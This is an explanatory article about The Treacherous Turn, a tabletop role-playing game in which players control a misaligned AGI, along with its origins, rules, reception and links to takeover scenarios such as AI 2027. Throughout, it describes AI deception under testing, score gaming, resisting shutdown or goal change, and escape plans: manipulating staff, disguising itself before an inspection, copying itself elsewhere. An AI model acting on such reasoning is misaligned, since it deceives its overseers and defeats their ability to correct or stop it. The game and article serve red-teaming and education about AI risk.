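# The Treacherous Turn: a tabletop role-playing game about a misaligned AI

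## What is The Treacherous Turn, and who made it?

The Treacherous Turn is a free tabletop role-playing game in which the players together control an artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with those of the people around it. Another participant plays those people and tries to make them behave realistically. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development and later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed the idea on a web forum in 2021. A small independent team turned it into a rulebook, an introductory scenario and a companion web tool, and finished the game in 2023.

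In a tabletop role-playing game, a few people play mostly by talking, around a table or on a call. They need no board and often no pieces. The games shop itch.io, on its category page *Tabletop role-playing game*, describes the form as playing a character within a set of rules, with speech determining the actions and dice usually deciding whether they succeed. *Dungeons & Dragons* is the best-known example. The game master, or GM, describes the world, plays all the characters the players don't, and rules on what happens.

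In the team's playtest scenario, for example, an AI runs in a nursing home and has noticed a large world outside that it cannot reach. A player might propose that the AI persuade a staff member to connect it to the internet. The GM then decides how that person would react, and if the answer is not obvious, somebody rolls dice.

The Treacherous Turn's players share a single character, whereas in most tabletop role-playing games each player has their own. The character is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. In the introductory scenario, for example, the AGI's goal sounds benign, but it scores points for expressions of human happiness rather than for happiness itself.

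### The idea behind the title

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI, on his account, behaves cooperatively, and its behaviour improves as it gets smarter. Once nobody can stop it any more, it drops the cooperation without warning and pursues its own values. (In lower case the phrase means Bostrom's hypothesis; with capitals it means the game.)

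The AI's goals stay the same at the turn, and only its power changes. *Treacherous Turn*, on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, explains that an agent that cannot take what it wants by force does well to trade and coordinate with others, and so may seem to have their interests at heart. With enough power, it can get more by other means. Similarly, the AI has reason to appear friendly while its operators can still shut it down or change its goals, but loses that reason once it can resist them. Every milestone that goes well also encourages researchers to make the system more intelligent, as the explainer *What is a “treacherous turn”?* points out, so the AI's good conduct helps it gain the power it is waiting for.

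This is why good behaviour by a weak AI would be poor evidence about a strong one. An observation tells two hypotheses apart only to the extent that one of them makes it more likely than the other. In symbols, the odds that an AI is aligned, after it has behaved well under testing, are

odds after = odds before × P(good behaviour | aligned) / P(good behaviour | misaligned).

Suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned AI behaves well 99% of the time. If a misaligned AI is too simple to hide anything and behaves well only 10% of the time, a clean record raises the probability of alignment from 50% to about 91%. If the misaligned AI instead understands that its makers are evaluating it, and therefore behaves well 95% of the time, the same record raises the probability to only about 51%. These numbers are invented, but they show why good behaviour is weak evidence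 of alignment when a misaligned AI would probably behave well too. More tests of the same kind hardly help if the AI can recognise each one as a test.

They also show where somebody could resist it. The AI has to understand its situation, plan ahead and keep up the deception, and a system that starts deceiving people before it is good at it may well give itself away. Bostrom worries about the case where it does not. In the game, the players know from the start that their character is misaligned, but the humans in the story do not.

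People had been discussing the idea for years before anyone proposed such a game. The forum's index of posts about it, also titled *Treacherous Turn*, includes a reading-group session that Katja Grace led on this part of Bostrom's book in November 2014, a toy model by Stuart Armstrong from January 2016, and a small simulated environment by Michaël Trazzi from July 2018.

### From a forum post to a rulebook

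Kokotajlo published "Two AI-risk-related game design ideas" on 5 August 2021, according to LessWrong's *Gaming (videogames/tabletop)* index. He had posted about a different game, "The AI Safety Game", in December 2020. One of the new ideas was a variant of the computer game *StarCraft* in which players could summon a more skilled player to help them, at the risk that the newcomer secretly wanted everyone else to lose. The other, an "AI Takeover RPG", already had the premise of the finished game, in which the players act as a secretly misaligned AI and the GM plays the rest of the world. He also listed possible mechanics for it, such as letting the players stop the clock and talk at length because their character thinks fast. Kokotajlo described his hopes for the two games as "silly fantasies" and offered encouragement to anyone who wanted to make them real, but he did not announce that he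 would build either one himself.

The people who took him up on it met through AI Safety Camp, a non-profit. According to EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*, it caters to students and early-career researchers who want to reduce the likelihood of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* advertised a virtual programme from January to May, in which teams would work for an hour on a normal weekday and seven hours on a weekend "sprint" day. It listed Kokotajlo among the mentors, who proposed the problems and supervised the work. It also said that some projects required no particular skills, or very unusual ones. A role-playing game fits that description better than the research papers, software and blog posts that made up most of the camp's output.

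The camp was in its sixth edition at the time and outlived the project. Its organisers used *AI Safety Camp 10* to recruit for a tenth edition, to run from January to April 2025.

About half a year after the camp ended, on 30 November 2022, Kokotajlo published a call for playtesters on behalf of a group of designers who he said were working on the game. The call offered five sessions of three to four hours each on the team's server on Discord, a chat service, with follow-up sessions a week later. It listed Friday the 2nd, Saturday the 3rd, Sunday the 4th and Tuesday the 6th without naming a month, but those weekdays match December 2022. Groups who preferred to play among themselves could ask for extra material, and perhaps for payment, if they sent back audio recordings of full sessions.

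The team then hoped to finish within three months. On the project site's *Web Tool* page, it said it planned to release the tool, the complete rules and the starter scenario together in late February 2023. Kokotajlo announced the game's completion in *The Treacherous Turn is finished* on 22 May 2023. Unless the team had quietly put the files online earlier, the game was about three months late, a small delay for a volunteer-sized project that had to complete a rulebook, a scenario and software. The project took a little under twenty-two months from the first forum post to the announcement.

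The team went on revising after that. Both the rulebook and the scenario on its download page date from 27 August 2023.

The camp project and the public playtests took place in 2022, and the full game was released in 2023, so it is easy to mistake 2022 for the publication date.

### Who did what

Kokotajlo had the idea, mentored the camp team and publicised the game, but it is harder to tell how much of the finished design is his. In *The Treacherous Turn is finished* he described the game as a camp project that he had mentored and that a "hardworking team" had since fleshed out, expanded and polished, and he did not list himself as a member of that team. When a reader of the 2022 call suggested a streamed session with well-known players, he sent the reader to the team's email address because they would have a better sense of whether and how to do it. He was also mentoring more than one project,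 since Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, who wrote about memes and AI alignment at the same camp, name him as their coach. However, he wrote "we" when he discussed how the game balanced fun against realism, so he may have had a hand in some of those choices. Overall, the credits suggest that he supplied the premise and advice and that other people wrote the rules.

The lead game designer was iris holloway, with Berbank Green as game design consultant. Aemilia Dixon managed the project. Changbai Li was lead web developer, a substantial job because the team developed a companion tool closely alongside the rules. The tool lets a group keep a shared record of its AGI, notes and plans, and helps the GM with the arithmetic. Cristian Trout was the graphic designer and Karl von Wendt the narrative consultant. Kokotajlo credited four other contributors: Cassandra Grotenhuis as editor, Eugene Lin as a second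 web developer, Jan Dornig as consultant on user experience, and Lillie Hale for layout and graphic design. He also thanked "numerous playtesters" without naming them.

Von Wendt is the only one of the ten who has described how he came to be there. He is a novelist who publishes in German under the pen name Karl Olsberg. By his own count he has written more than fifty books, including *Das System* (2007), a bestseller about an AI out of control. He says he wrote it with no idea how that could really happen. He described his time at the camp in a comment on an assessment of the programme by an independent alignment researcher, who had interviewed some of its participants and mentors. He had a doctorate in symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming machines with explicit rules, but he was a writer, not a researcher. He was also 61 and at the end of his career, while the programme was for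 people starting theirs. He says he got in because the camp had for once put a "non-serious" topic, the game, on its agenda.

He had come mostly to learn and to meet people. He left feeling that he knew much less about alignment than he had thought, and took this as a sure sign that he had learned a lot. He believed he could offer publicity in return. He had asked a German institute for technology assessment whether it was working on AI alignment, and concluded from the reply that it was not even aware of a problem. He hoped his next novel, and perhaps the game, would help spread the message, and he recommended that the camp broaden its scope in this way again.

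Olsberg's comment is as much a thank-you note to the organisers as a report, and he writes little in it about how the team divided the work. But it helps explain why a research programme produced a game. The project attracted someone with a skill that the camp's usual projects had no use for, and he stayed with the camp. In early 2023, while the game was still unfinished, he was preparing to lead his own camp project on written stories of AI failure. He also credited the camp with making him expect AGI much sooner.

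### Distribution, licence and upkeep

The game is free to download, and there is no sign of a printed edition. The team offers two archives on the game's *Downloads* page and hosts the files on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first archive contains the core rules, in four chapters, with instructions for the players and advice for the GM. The second contains the introductory scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, which the team aims at players and GMs new to the game.

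The team describes The Treacherous Turn as "open-source" on its itch.io page. The term normally means that a licence allows anyone to use, change and share the work, but the team names no licence on that page or the download page. This doesn't affect groups that only want to play the game. Anyone who wanted to publish a translation or sell an adapted version would have to ask permission, because ordinary copyright applies without a licence.

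The game's funding is also unclear. The team names no funder and calls the game "research-supported", which could mean that a research grant paid for it or that the designers drew on research. The team seems to have had a little money, since it was willing to consider paying for recordings of playtests. The camp had received $600,000 by July 2022, according to figures listed by EA Forum contributors. The Future Fund gave $290,000 of this, Effective Altruism Funds gave $180,000, and the other $130,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those grants went to the camp as a whole, and nothing links any of the money to the game.

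The latest known version is from 27 August 2023, though the team has not announced an end to the project. The rulebook will remain usable even if they stop maintaining it, but the web tool needs someone to keep a server running.

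## How is the game played?

The Treacherous Turn is played through the usual conversation between players and GM, with added rules that limit what the AGI is good at and how much thinking it can do. The game is set in "the near future of the modern world", according to its itch.io page. A group therefore doesn't need an invented geography or history, and the GM can often settle a question by considering what a real company or nurse would do.

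### Several players, one mind

The players share one character, an AGI, and divide it by field of knowledge. Its areas of expertise are called *theories*, and the team lists four on its website: physical, agentic, epistemic and digital. The team doesn't define them there, but judging by their names, physical theory presumably covers matter and machines, agentic theory the behaviour of people and other agents, epistemic theory knowledge and reasoning, and digital theory computers and software. The full list may be longer.

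Each player typically controls one of these specialisations. For example, one player might control the AGI's understanding of people while another controls its engineering. Players also manage their specialisation's *upgrades* and *insights*. The game's web-tool page doesn't define either term, but an upgrade is evidently an improvement to the AGI, and an insight is probably something it has worked out.

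Giving each player a specialisation means that everyone has something to contribute. Without it, the most talkative of four people sharing one character could easily end up playing the whole game, whereas in *Dungeons & Dragons* a quiet player still decides what their own fighter does. Specialisation doesn't settle disagreements about a plan, and the team's website has no rule for them, so groups may have to argue it out.

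### Compute, turns and stages

The AGI also has a limited supply of compute, or computing power, which the game counts in points. Players spend these points on *computational actions*, which may take time to finish. The web tool has templates for some common actions that fill in some of the details automatically, and it tracks when each action is complete.

Players use the compute tracker most often in *long mode*, when game time advances in turns. The name implies there is also a shorter mode, probably for scenes that a group plays moment by moment, such as a conversation with a suspicious engineer. The team does not say on its website how long a turn lasts or how much compute an action uses.

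Other events happen in the game world while the AGI is busy. In *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, Kokotajlo lists "background events" among the things the web tool tracks for the GM. A background event might be a safety inspection due in a week or a rival company's product launch.

Compute and background events can make waiting a gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan to escape the laboratory has a 40% chance of working now. An upgrade would raise that to 70%, but the AGI needs three turns to accumulate enough compute for it. If the humans have a 10% chance of discovering the scheme each turn, the AGI has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of staying undetected for all three. Waiting then gives it a 51% chance of success overall (73% of 70%), so it should wait. If the risk of discovery is 20% per turn, the overall chance falls to 36%, and the players should act at once. The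 two options are equally good at a risk of about 17%. The AI in Bostrom's hypothesis has the same timing problem, and in the game the players have to solve it without knowing the percentages.

A campaign, meaning a series of linked sessions, also passes through stages. The team's download page names only Stage 1, "Confinement". The AGI presumably enters a later stage when it escapes its makers' control. The page lists a starting stage for the introductory scenario, which suggests that other scenarios can begin later, with an AGI that has already escaped. It also shows whether a scenario needs any *rules modules*. These seem to be optional sets of extra rules that a group adds when a scenario calls for them, although "module" often means a ready-made adventure in tabletop gaming.

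The team built the web tool around these rules. Each campaign has a session ID and a single page, and when one person edits it, everyone else sees the change. The page has four tabs:

- **Info** holds the basic facts of the campaign and the group's notes.
- **Specializations** lists the AGI's theories, with the upgrades and insights that belong to each.
- **Event Log** is where players write down plans as they think of them, along with any numbers they will need. When the AGI carries out a plan, the players mark it as final and it turns green, so the log gradually becomes a rough history of the campaign.
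- **Compute Tracker** records the points spent, the actions under way and the passing of turns.

The finished tool also manages dice rolls. The team's website doesn't explain the dice procedure, such as which dice to roll and what counts as a success. A commenter on Kokotajlo's announcement reported that somebody had made a YouTube video explaining the basic mechanics.

### The starter scenario

The smile-counting AGI of *A Game Called Reality* is a game-playing system that can adapt to new games, and it is now in an unfamiliar one, the real world. In the nursing-home version the team playtested in 2022, it wanted to reach the internet to learn more and get out to see the rest of the game. The team's summary of the finished version mentions the game-playing AGI but not the nursing home, so the setting may have changed.

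The score is close to what a nursing home would want, but not the same. Music, visitors and good jokes usually make residents happier and also make them smile. But suppose the AGI has a free afternoon. It could play cards with one lonely resident, who would enjoy it and smile twenty times. It could also persuade the staff to photograph thirty residents for their families and get five smiles from each, although most are tired and would rather be left alone. The cards would earn 20 points and the photographs 150, so the AGI chooses the photographs. It has not misunderstood its instructions or malfunctioned. The AGI would also gain little by keeping a resident with Parkinson's disease company, because the illness can stiffen the face and she may hardly smile even when she is happy.

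The same score gives the AGI a reason to leave the nursing home, since there are perhaps fifty people inside and billions outside. An AGI that only wants more smiles will want access to more people, and it will want to stay on because it scores nothing while it is off. The players can work this out within a session, without being told that their character is ambitious.

The AGI starts with physical, agentic and epistemic theory. On the download page of The Treacherous Turn, the team warns that digital obstacles are prominent in the scenario but the AGI lacks digital theory. This rules out hacking, which most new players would probably try first, so they have to work through people and objects instead. If a locked computer stands between the AGI and the internet, it helps to ask who normally unlocks it, what that person wants, and what they might agree to do. The team doesn't say on the page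 whether an AGI without a theory can still attempt tasks that call for it with worse odds, or whether it can acquire the theory later.

The team describes the scenario's tone as low-stakes and lighthearted, and says it rewards players who take risks and try outlandish plans. Progress comes easily, and setbacks are "informative rather than punishing", so a failed plan should teach the players something about the humans without ending the game. This is sensible for a first session, though it gives players less reason to be as patient as Bostrom expects a treacherous AI to be.

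### One round, as an illustration

None of the characters, plans or numbers in this example come from the published scenario. Three players jointly control an AGI that runs on a tablet. The staff carry the tablet from room to room so that residents can play draughts against the AGI. The GM says that one afternoon a resident, Mrs Okafor, laughs at her grandson's face on her phone. The player with epistemic theory asks whether the AGI has seen this before. The GM replies that it has, and that phones often show people who never come through the door. The players conclude that there are many more people elsewhere, and that the phones can reach them.

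Without digital theory, the AGI has little idea how to do this. The players write two plans in the Event Log. The AGI could ask Mrs Okafor to hold her phone up to the tablet's camera during the next call, so that it can watch. Or it could suggest to Tom, who organises activities, that the residents might enjoy a draughts match against another nursing home. Tom would then have to arrange a connection himself.

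The player with agentic theory prefers the match because Tom is proud of his tournaments. The player with physical theory points out that the tablet's battery is nearly flat and Tom goes home at five, so they should ask him now. The GM thinks Tom would love the idea but his manager might object on privacy grounds. Since the outcome is uncertain, a player rolls dice. On a good roll, the manager allows one supervised match on Friday. On a bad roll, she asks the supplier why a draughts program has started looking for opponents, and the supplier books a visit for Thursday.

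The players mark the plan as final, and the group switches to long mode to cover the days in between. Say the AGI has six compute points. After a good roll, the players might spend four on studying how Tom makes decisions and two on learning a card game the residents like, which would bring in some smiles right away. After a bad roll, the supplier's visit becomes a background event and gets closer every turn. The players may then want to spend all six points on making the AGI look like an ordinary draughts program by Thursday.

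### What became of the first proposal

Kokotajlo's 2021 proposal contained several stranger mechanics. Many of them addressed the difficulty of having ordinary people play a character that is supposed to think faster, and eventually better, than people do.

An earlier idea for representing the AI's speed was to let players stop the clock and question the GM about the world. A statistic would record how fast the AI was running, and a fast enough AI might do a year's research in an instant of game time. The compute rules keep part of this idea, since they also treat thinking as an activity with a measurable rate. But compute works as a budget, so points that go into one project are not available for another. The team's public descriptions of the game do not mention a formal right to stop the clock. Players may not miss it much, because most GMs already let a group talk before it acts.

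To represent the AI's judgment, he proposed "undo" tokens. The AI would earn one each time it improved itself, and the players could spend one to cancel what they had just done, or several to go back further. In the story, the AI would never have made the mistake, because it had foreseen the result. The idea is elegant because it lets players act with more foresight than they have. It doesn't appear in the team's public descriptions, though one of the upgrades in the rulebook might do something similar.

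Two of his other mechanics would have changed how people talk at the table. If the AI had copies that could not communicate, the GM would take some of the players into another room to play one of the copies. If human overseers had tools for reading the AI's thoughts, a player would raise the alarm by saying certain words, and the list of forbidden words would grow over time. The team mentions neither mechanic in public. The web tool shows everyone in a session the same notes, which would get in the way of playing in separate rooms unless the GM opened a second session. A group would need only a sheet of paper to add forbidden words as a house rule.

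The finished game includes self-improvement in the form of upgrades. Kokotajlo wanted some improvements to risk producing a new AI whose goals differed from the old one's, so that the players would face an alignment problem of their own. An AGI that wants smiles, for example, would have good reason to refuse an upgrade that might leave it wanting something else. The team does not say on its website whether upgrades in the finished game carry this risk. If they are always safe, the players never have to make that choice.

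The more conventional parts of the proposal fared better. Kokotajlo wanted statistics suited to an AI, such as hacking and modelling humans, in place of strength and toughness, and the theories serve roughly that purpose. A reader had recommended building on GURPS, an existing set of role-playing rules that already covered characters with no body and an enhanced sense of time, but the team published its own core rules. Kokotajlo also wanted scenarios at different levels of difficulty, and hoped these would grow into a library of tested material for GMs. The team's labels for difficulty, starting stage and required modules would suit such a library, but its download page offers only one scenario, for beginners.

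## What was the game meant to achieve, and how was it received?

Kokotajlo's first proposal, in 2021, included a "success fantasy" in which the game was fun, a great many people played it, and their play changed how people think about AI risk. When the game was finished in 2023, he recommended it more modestly, as an enjoyable way to think like a misaligned AI. Hardly anyone has written publicly about playing it, so an outsider can't tell whether it achieved most of these aims.

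### The success fantasy

Kokotajlo's first hope was that the game would get "a ton of people" to red team AI risk. Red teaming means looking for weaknesses in a plan by taking the adversary's side, as the players do in this game. He thought this would finally put an end to a common reply to worries about AI, that people can always pull the plug if the system does anything suspicious. He also wanted to put an end to more sophisticated versions of that reply.

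Playing might work here because players have to think about the plug from the AGI's side. Someone who gives this reply probably imagines standing next to the plug and watching an AI that is obviously misbehaving. Players might decide to do nothing suspicious until a copy of the AGI is running somewhere else, or to make the AGI so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. A player who has come up with a plan like that needs little persuading that the reply is incomplete.

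To succeed at this, the game would have to be played by people who believe a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged, and they would have to still doubt that some weeks later. Nobody seems to have surveyed players before and after a session. The audience is also a problem, because Kokotajlo advertised the game on LessWrong, where many readers have long been familiar with the arguments about unplugging an AI. If 95 out of 100 players already reject the idea that unplugging would work, the game can change the minds of at most five.

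He also hoped that play would reveal new threat models, meaning accounts of how an AI could come to do serious harm, and add detail to existing ones. This should be the easiest aim to check, because someone could write up a new threat model and credit the session it came from. No such write-up seems to be public, but a researcher might well spend months developing an idea from a game and never mention the game. Kokotajlo hoped for "success stories" as well, in which the arrival of powerful AI goes well for plausible reasons.

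The third aim was to test alignment strategies, particularly those meant for a slow, multipolar takeoff, in which AI improves gradually and no single system or group is far ahead of the rest. The game would achieve this if someone dropped or repaired a strategy because players had found a way around it. The published scenario is poorly suited to such tests because it is a lighthearted introduction with one confined AGI. A group would have to write its own scenario with several AIs and the strategy it wanted to test.

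Finally, Kokotajlo wanted the game to prepare people, as wargames prepare armies, for "Crunch Time", the period when decisions about powerful AI would matter most. He thought the organisers could watch games played by their friends in machine learning and policy, and so learn to predict what scientists, chief executives and politicians would do.

The finished game is not ideal for this aim, because the players act as the AI. If a government adviser plays, the others learn how she thinks an AI would behave, but little about how she would behave in her own job. They would learn more about that if she were the GM. Other exercises give participants the human roles. In *AI Risk Scenario Roleplay*, Allgaier offered a Berlin group an exercise in which people could play the US president, the head of an AI company or the head of the National Security Agency at a five-day summit. Adler's *A crisis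 simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is one first-hand account of a different crisis exercise with an AI role, run by the team behind *AI 2027*.

### What the finished game promised

In the May 2023 announcement, Kokotajlo was more modest and did not repeat the hopes about policy people or the plug. He still thought it valuable to red team AI safety from the perspective of a misaligned AGI, and called the game a fun way to do that while exploring whatever ideas a group found plausible or interesting. He said it probably wasn't for readers who didn't enjoy tabletop role-playing games or had no time for them.

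He did suggest that people could turn their views about the future into scenarios for the game. Someone could start with assumptions about the most likely path to AGI, the safety strategy the laboratories will adopt and how governments will regulate them, then post the resulting scenario on the game's Discord server for others to play. The team's download page has no such scenarios, though members may have shared some on the server.

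The starter scenario is also meant to teach. On its download page, The Treacherous Turn's team says it should familiarise players with the game's mechanics and "some basic AI safety concepts", but doesn't list the concepts. One is surely the gap between a score and what it is supposed to measure. A simple test of the teaching would be to ask newcomers, a week after playing, why an AI that maximises smiles might be dangerous, and compare their answers with those of people who spent the same evening reading an introduction to AI safety. There is no sign that anyone has done this.

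One anecdote gives the general idea some support. A commenter on the 2021 proposal had run a *Dungeons & Dragons* campaign in which the characters had to stop a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In the campaign, it made paperclip golems, which made more paperclips. The commenter doubted that this was the best preparation for the real world, but found it useful for introducing players to the concept.

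### Signs of use

The clearest public figures on the game's reception are the votes on its LessWrong posts. By March 2025, the 2021 proposal had 48 points and nine comments, the 2022 call for playtesters had 53 points and five comments, and the 2023 announcement had 55 points and five comments. The call for playtesters had the same totals in LessWrong's *Games (posts describing)* in November 2026. These are respectable scores for posts about games there, since a 2021 post about Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, had 51.

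Forum votes are a poor guide to how many people play a game, though. *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first eleven days in 2017. The LessWrong post that linked to it got two points and no comments.

The team's download page gives no download figures, and The Treacherous Turn's itch.io page has no visible ratings or reviews. There seem to be no public session reports, reviews by experienced role-players, or accounts of anyone using the game in a course or at an event. The team has not published what it learned from its playtesters. The YouTube video explaining the rules is a small sign of independent interest.

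None of this shows that the game failed. Most groups that play role-playing games at home never write about it, and the team held its public playtests on Discord, where outsiders can't easily search for what people said.

The better-documented games had organisers who were present when people played. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Allgaier reported about 70 participants and "positive feedback" from two sessions at a conference in Berlin, but he was the organiser and gave no details of the feedback. The Treacherous Turn is a free download, so its designers may never hear about a session.

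### Comments and the argument about fun

The forum reaction was friendly but very small. The three threads had 19 comments in total, including replies from Kokotajlo, so they reflect the views of a few interested people and are little guide to those of the wider alignment community. One commenter who had read part of the rulebook found it "neat". Another replied late to the call for playtesters, asking to join a game, and found that the Discord invitation had expired.

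A commenter in that thread also suggested streaming a session with well-known people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Viewers could learn about alignment while being entertained, and the stream would advertise the game. The commenter admitted the idea could flop, and wondered whether people known for streaming tabletop games would be a better choice. No such stream seems to have taken place.

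A commenter on the announcement asked whether anyone had given the rules to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and invited it to play. The reply was "Not as far as I know", with encouragement to try.

The most substantial criticism concerned how Kokotajlo had presented the game. A reader who shared the announcement in a local chat group reported that one member felt "mild skeptical distaste" because it put usefulness for red teaming ahead of fun. The reader had felt something similar, because the wording recalled awful political art and suggested that the game probably wasn't very good. Reading the start of the rulebook changed this reader's mind, but other people might never get that far.

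Kokotajlo agreed with the reader that political art is typically awful, but said that the game was "approximately 100% optimized to be fun" because everyone involved had known from the beginning that it would be useless otherwise. The team had put some thought into realism, but he thought this made the game more fun and said he would have included it even if he had not cared about the game's impact.

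His answer deals with how the team designed the game, while the complaint was about how he advertised it. The reader's change of mind suggests that both were right. The announcement opened its case for the game with red teaming, which appeals to people who already worry about AI but may put off those who just want a good game. If the aim is to reach people who still think an AI could simply be unplugged, the announcement should have started with why the game is fun to play.

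It is less clear that realism always adds to the fun. Realism can help, because players enjoy outwitting people who behave sensibly and soon get bored with plans that work only because the guards are idiots. But a realistic AGI might spend two years politely answering emails and waiting, and few groups would want to play that. A commenter on the 2021 proposal had warned that role-playing games tend to follow human-like stories and whatever is fun, especially when nobody knows what an AGI would really do. *A browser game about AI safety*, which describes another game, The Choice Before Us, is more open about this conflict. It calls the game "optimized to be a game" and says that making it fun required trade-offs, though the game tries to keep to the spirit of reality.

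A designer can set out to make a fun game about AI safety and fail. In the EA Forum discussion *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, a developer described making four prototypes of a strategy game about AI safety, none of which felt fun "no matter how I spin it". The developer gave up and moved to a different kind of game. Role-playing games may have an advantage because their players already enjoy secret plans and elaborate break-ins, and a misaligned AI has reason to attempt both.

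### The dispute over a $100,000 video game

In a 2024 argument on the EA Forum, people raised the same doubts about a different project. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, had approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, which is that an AI pursuing almost any goal has reason to keep people from switching it off. The game would therefore have addressed the same complacent assumption that Kokotajlo wanted to end, that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI.

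Almost two years later, a critic could find no trace of the game. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned. The critic also doubted that the new game would have been worth the money even if it had appeared, since Rob Miles had already explained the problem in popular videos in 2017. The critic estimated that the same $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children or paid for cataract surgery for around 4,000 people. Another participant argued that such grants damage the reputation of effective altruism, the movement behind the fund, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and that they could even have a negative effect overall if they put people off AI safety altogether.

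The fund's main evaluator of the grant conceded that it looked bad in retrospect and said they probably wouldn't make it again, but still considered video games a promising way to explain safety ideas. They pointed out that most new ventures produce nothing and that $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. The fund had also made the grant when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. Another fund manager believed that the developer had put in the promised hours. Other defenders said that the fund existed to make risky bets on the long-term future, so spending the money on malaria or eye surgery would have broken its promise to donors.

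The participants disagreed about the influence of *Universal Paperclips*. Another member of the fund's staff thought it was a good game that conveyed the core ideas faithfully, but knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety work because of it. They reasoned that if such a successful game hadn't had that effect, others would probably do worse. The evaluator replied that they knew several people who had come across safety ideas through it. One participant had played it six to twelve months before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and thought it had made the book's ideas easier to absorb. Another compared it to advertising, which companies pay for although hardly anyone can name a decision they made because of a single advert.

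The advertising argument depends on a large audience. Suppose that one player in 50,000 takes up work on AI safety because of a game (the rate is invented). With 450,000 players, *Universal Paperclips* would have produced nine such people, who would be easy to miss. At the same rate, The Treacherous Turn would produce an average of 0.02 if it had 1,000 players. A small tabletop game therefore has to affect each player far more to recruit as many people. It might, since players spend hours arguing aloud about what a misaligned AI should do next, but nobody has measured this.

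The critics' simplest complaint does not apply to The Treacherous Turn, because the team finished the game and anyone can download it. It is harder to judge whether the game was good value without knowing what it cost.

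## How does the game relate to written takeover scenarios and AI wargames?

The Treacherous Turn is one of several attempts to think about advanced AI by working through a detailed story. Some people publish takeover scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI systems might come to hold power over humanity. Others run tabletop exercises, or wargames, in which people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself in a crisis. Kokotajlo has done both, and the game came out between his two best-known scenarios. Nobody involved in his later work seems to have said that the game influenced it.

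### The case for writing scenarios

In *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, Kokotajlo called scenario-writing "a massively underrated forecasting and planning exercise". This was partly why he suggested that players turn their own expectations about AGI, safety strategies and regulation into scenarios for the game. The writer would benefit from working out the details even if nobody played the scenario.

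In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later compared predicting the arrival of superhuman AI to predicting how a third world war would go. They still thought it was worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Describing the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions also let other people check years later who was right.

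The argument about planning is more developed. Kokotajlo directs a non-profit called the AI Futures Project. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that supporters of any ambitious proposal test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next. For example, many people want the United States to beat China to AGI. If it does so by a year, the story has to include what the United States does with that year.

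The project's experience is better evidence than its hypothetical examples. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, its staff realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop it, and they also changed their current policy priorities.

Scenarios also have drawbacks, and the project acknowledges several. A story follows a single path, and readers can't tell which parts of it the writer is confident about. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true, even though every step looks likely. Psychologists have found that people rate events as more probable when they can easily imagine them, so writing a detailed story may make its author more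 confident in it, when the added detail should make them less confident. To address these problems, the project writes several scenarios and favors policies that would work in many of them.

### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, the same month as his proposal for the game. In an introduction that the forum user Manuel reposted, he says he had intended to continue his predictions to AGI, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the scenario got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, it predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing.

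The game is about what happens once an AGI exists and has goals of its own, the part of the story that Kokotajlo left out in 2021. He covered that part in a written scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, almost two years after the game was finished. The scenario's team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page puts the number of exercises at "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants. Mentoring the game may have helped Kokotajlo run these exercises, but the scenario's credits don't mention the game.

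*AI 2027* contains a treacherous turn. In one of its two endings, people trust the AI more with each week that passes without any sign of treachery, and then in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

Agent-4, the misaligned AI in AI 2027, is more patient than most players would be. It works against the fictional company that built it but doesn't try to escape from the company's datacentre. As long as it seems aligned, the company will trust it with more work, including the design of its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. AI 2027 explains in a footnote, which Manuel also reproduced, that the AI would probably lose more than it gained by escaping, since somebody would eventually notice. The footnote adds that this could be wrong, for example because the AI might find it difficult to align its successor. The Treacherous Turn takes the more traditional view that a misaligned AI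 would try to escape, and its first stage starts with the AI in confinement. Trying to get out gives players something to do, while Agent-4's strategy would have them spend several sessions diligently doing the company's work.

Von Wendt, the game's narrative consultant, also worked on written scenarios in his AI Safety Camp project on failure stories. *A friendly face another failure story* probably came out of that project, since its title matches the theme and its writers refer to themselves as "we". The story is set in 2026, after a company called MegaAI has spent a year and a half training a language model that beats the average human on every accepted test of intelligence. After Kokotajlo commented on the story, the writers added a few lines of dialogue to a chapter called "Takeover from within".

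### Who plays the AI, and who plays everyone else

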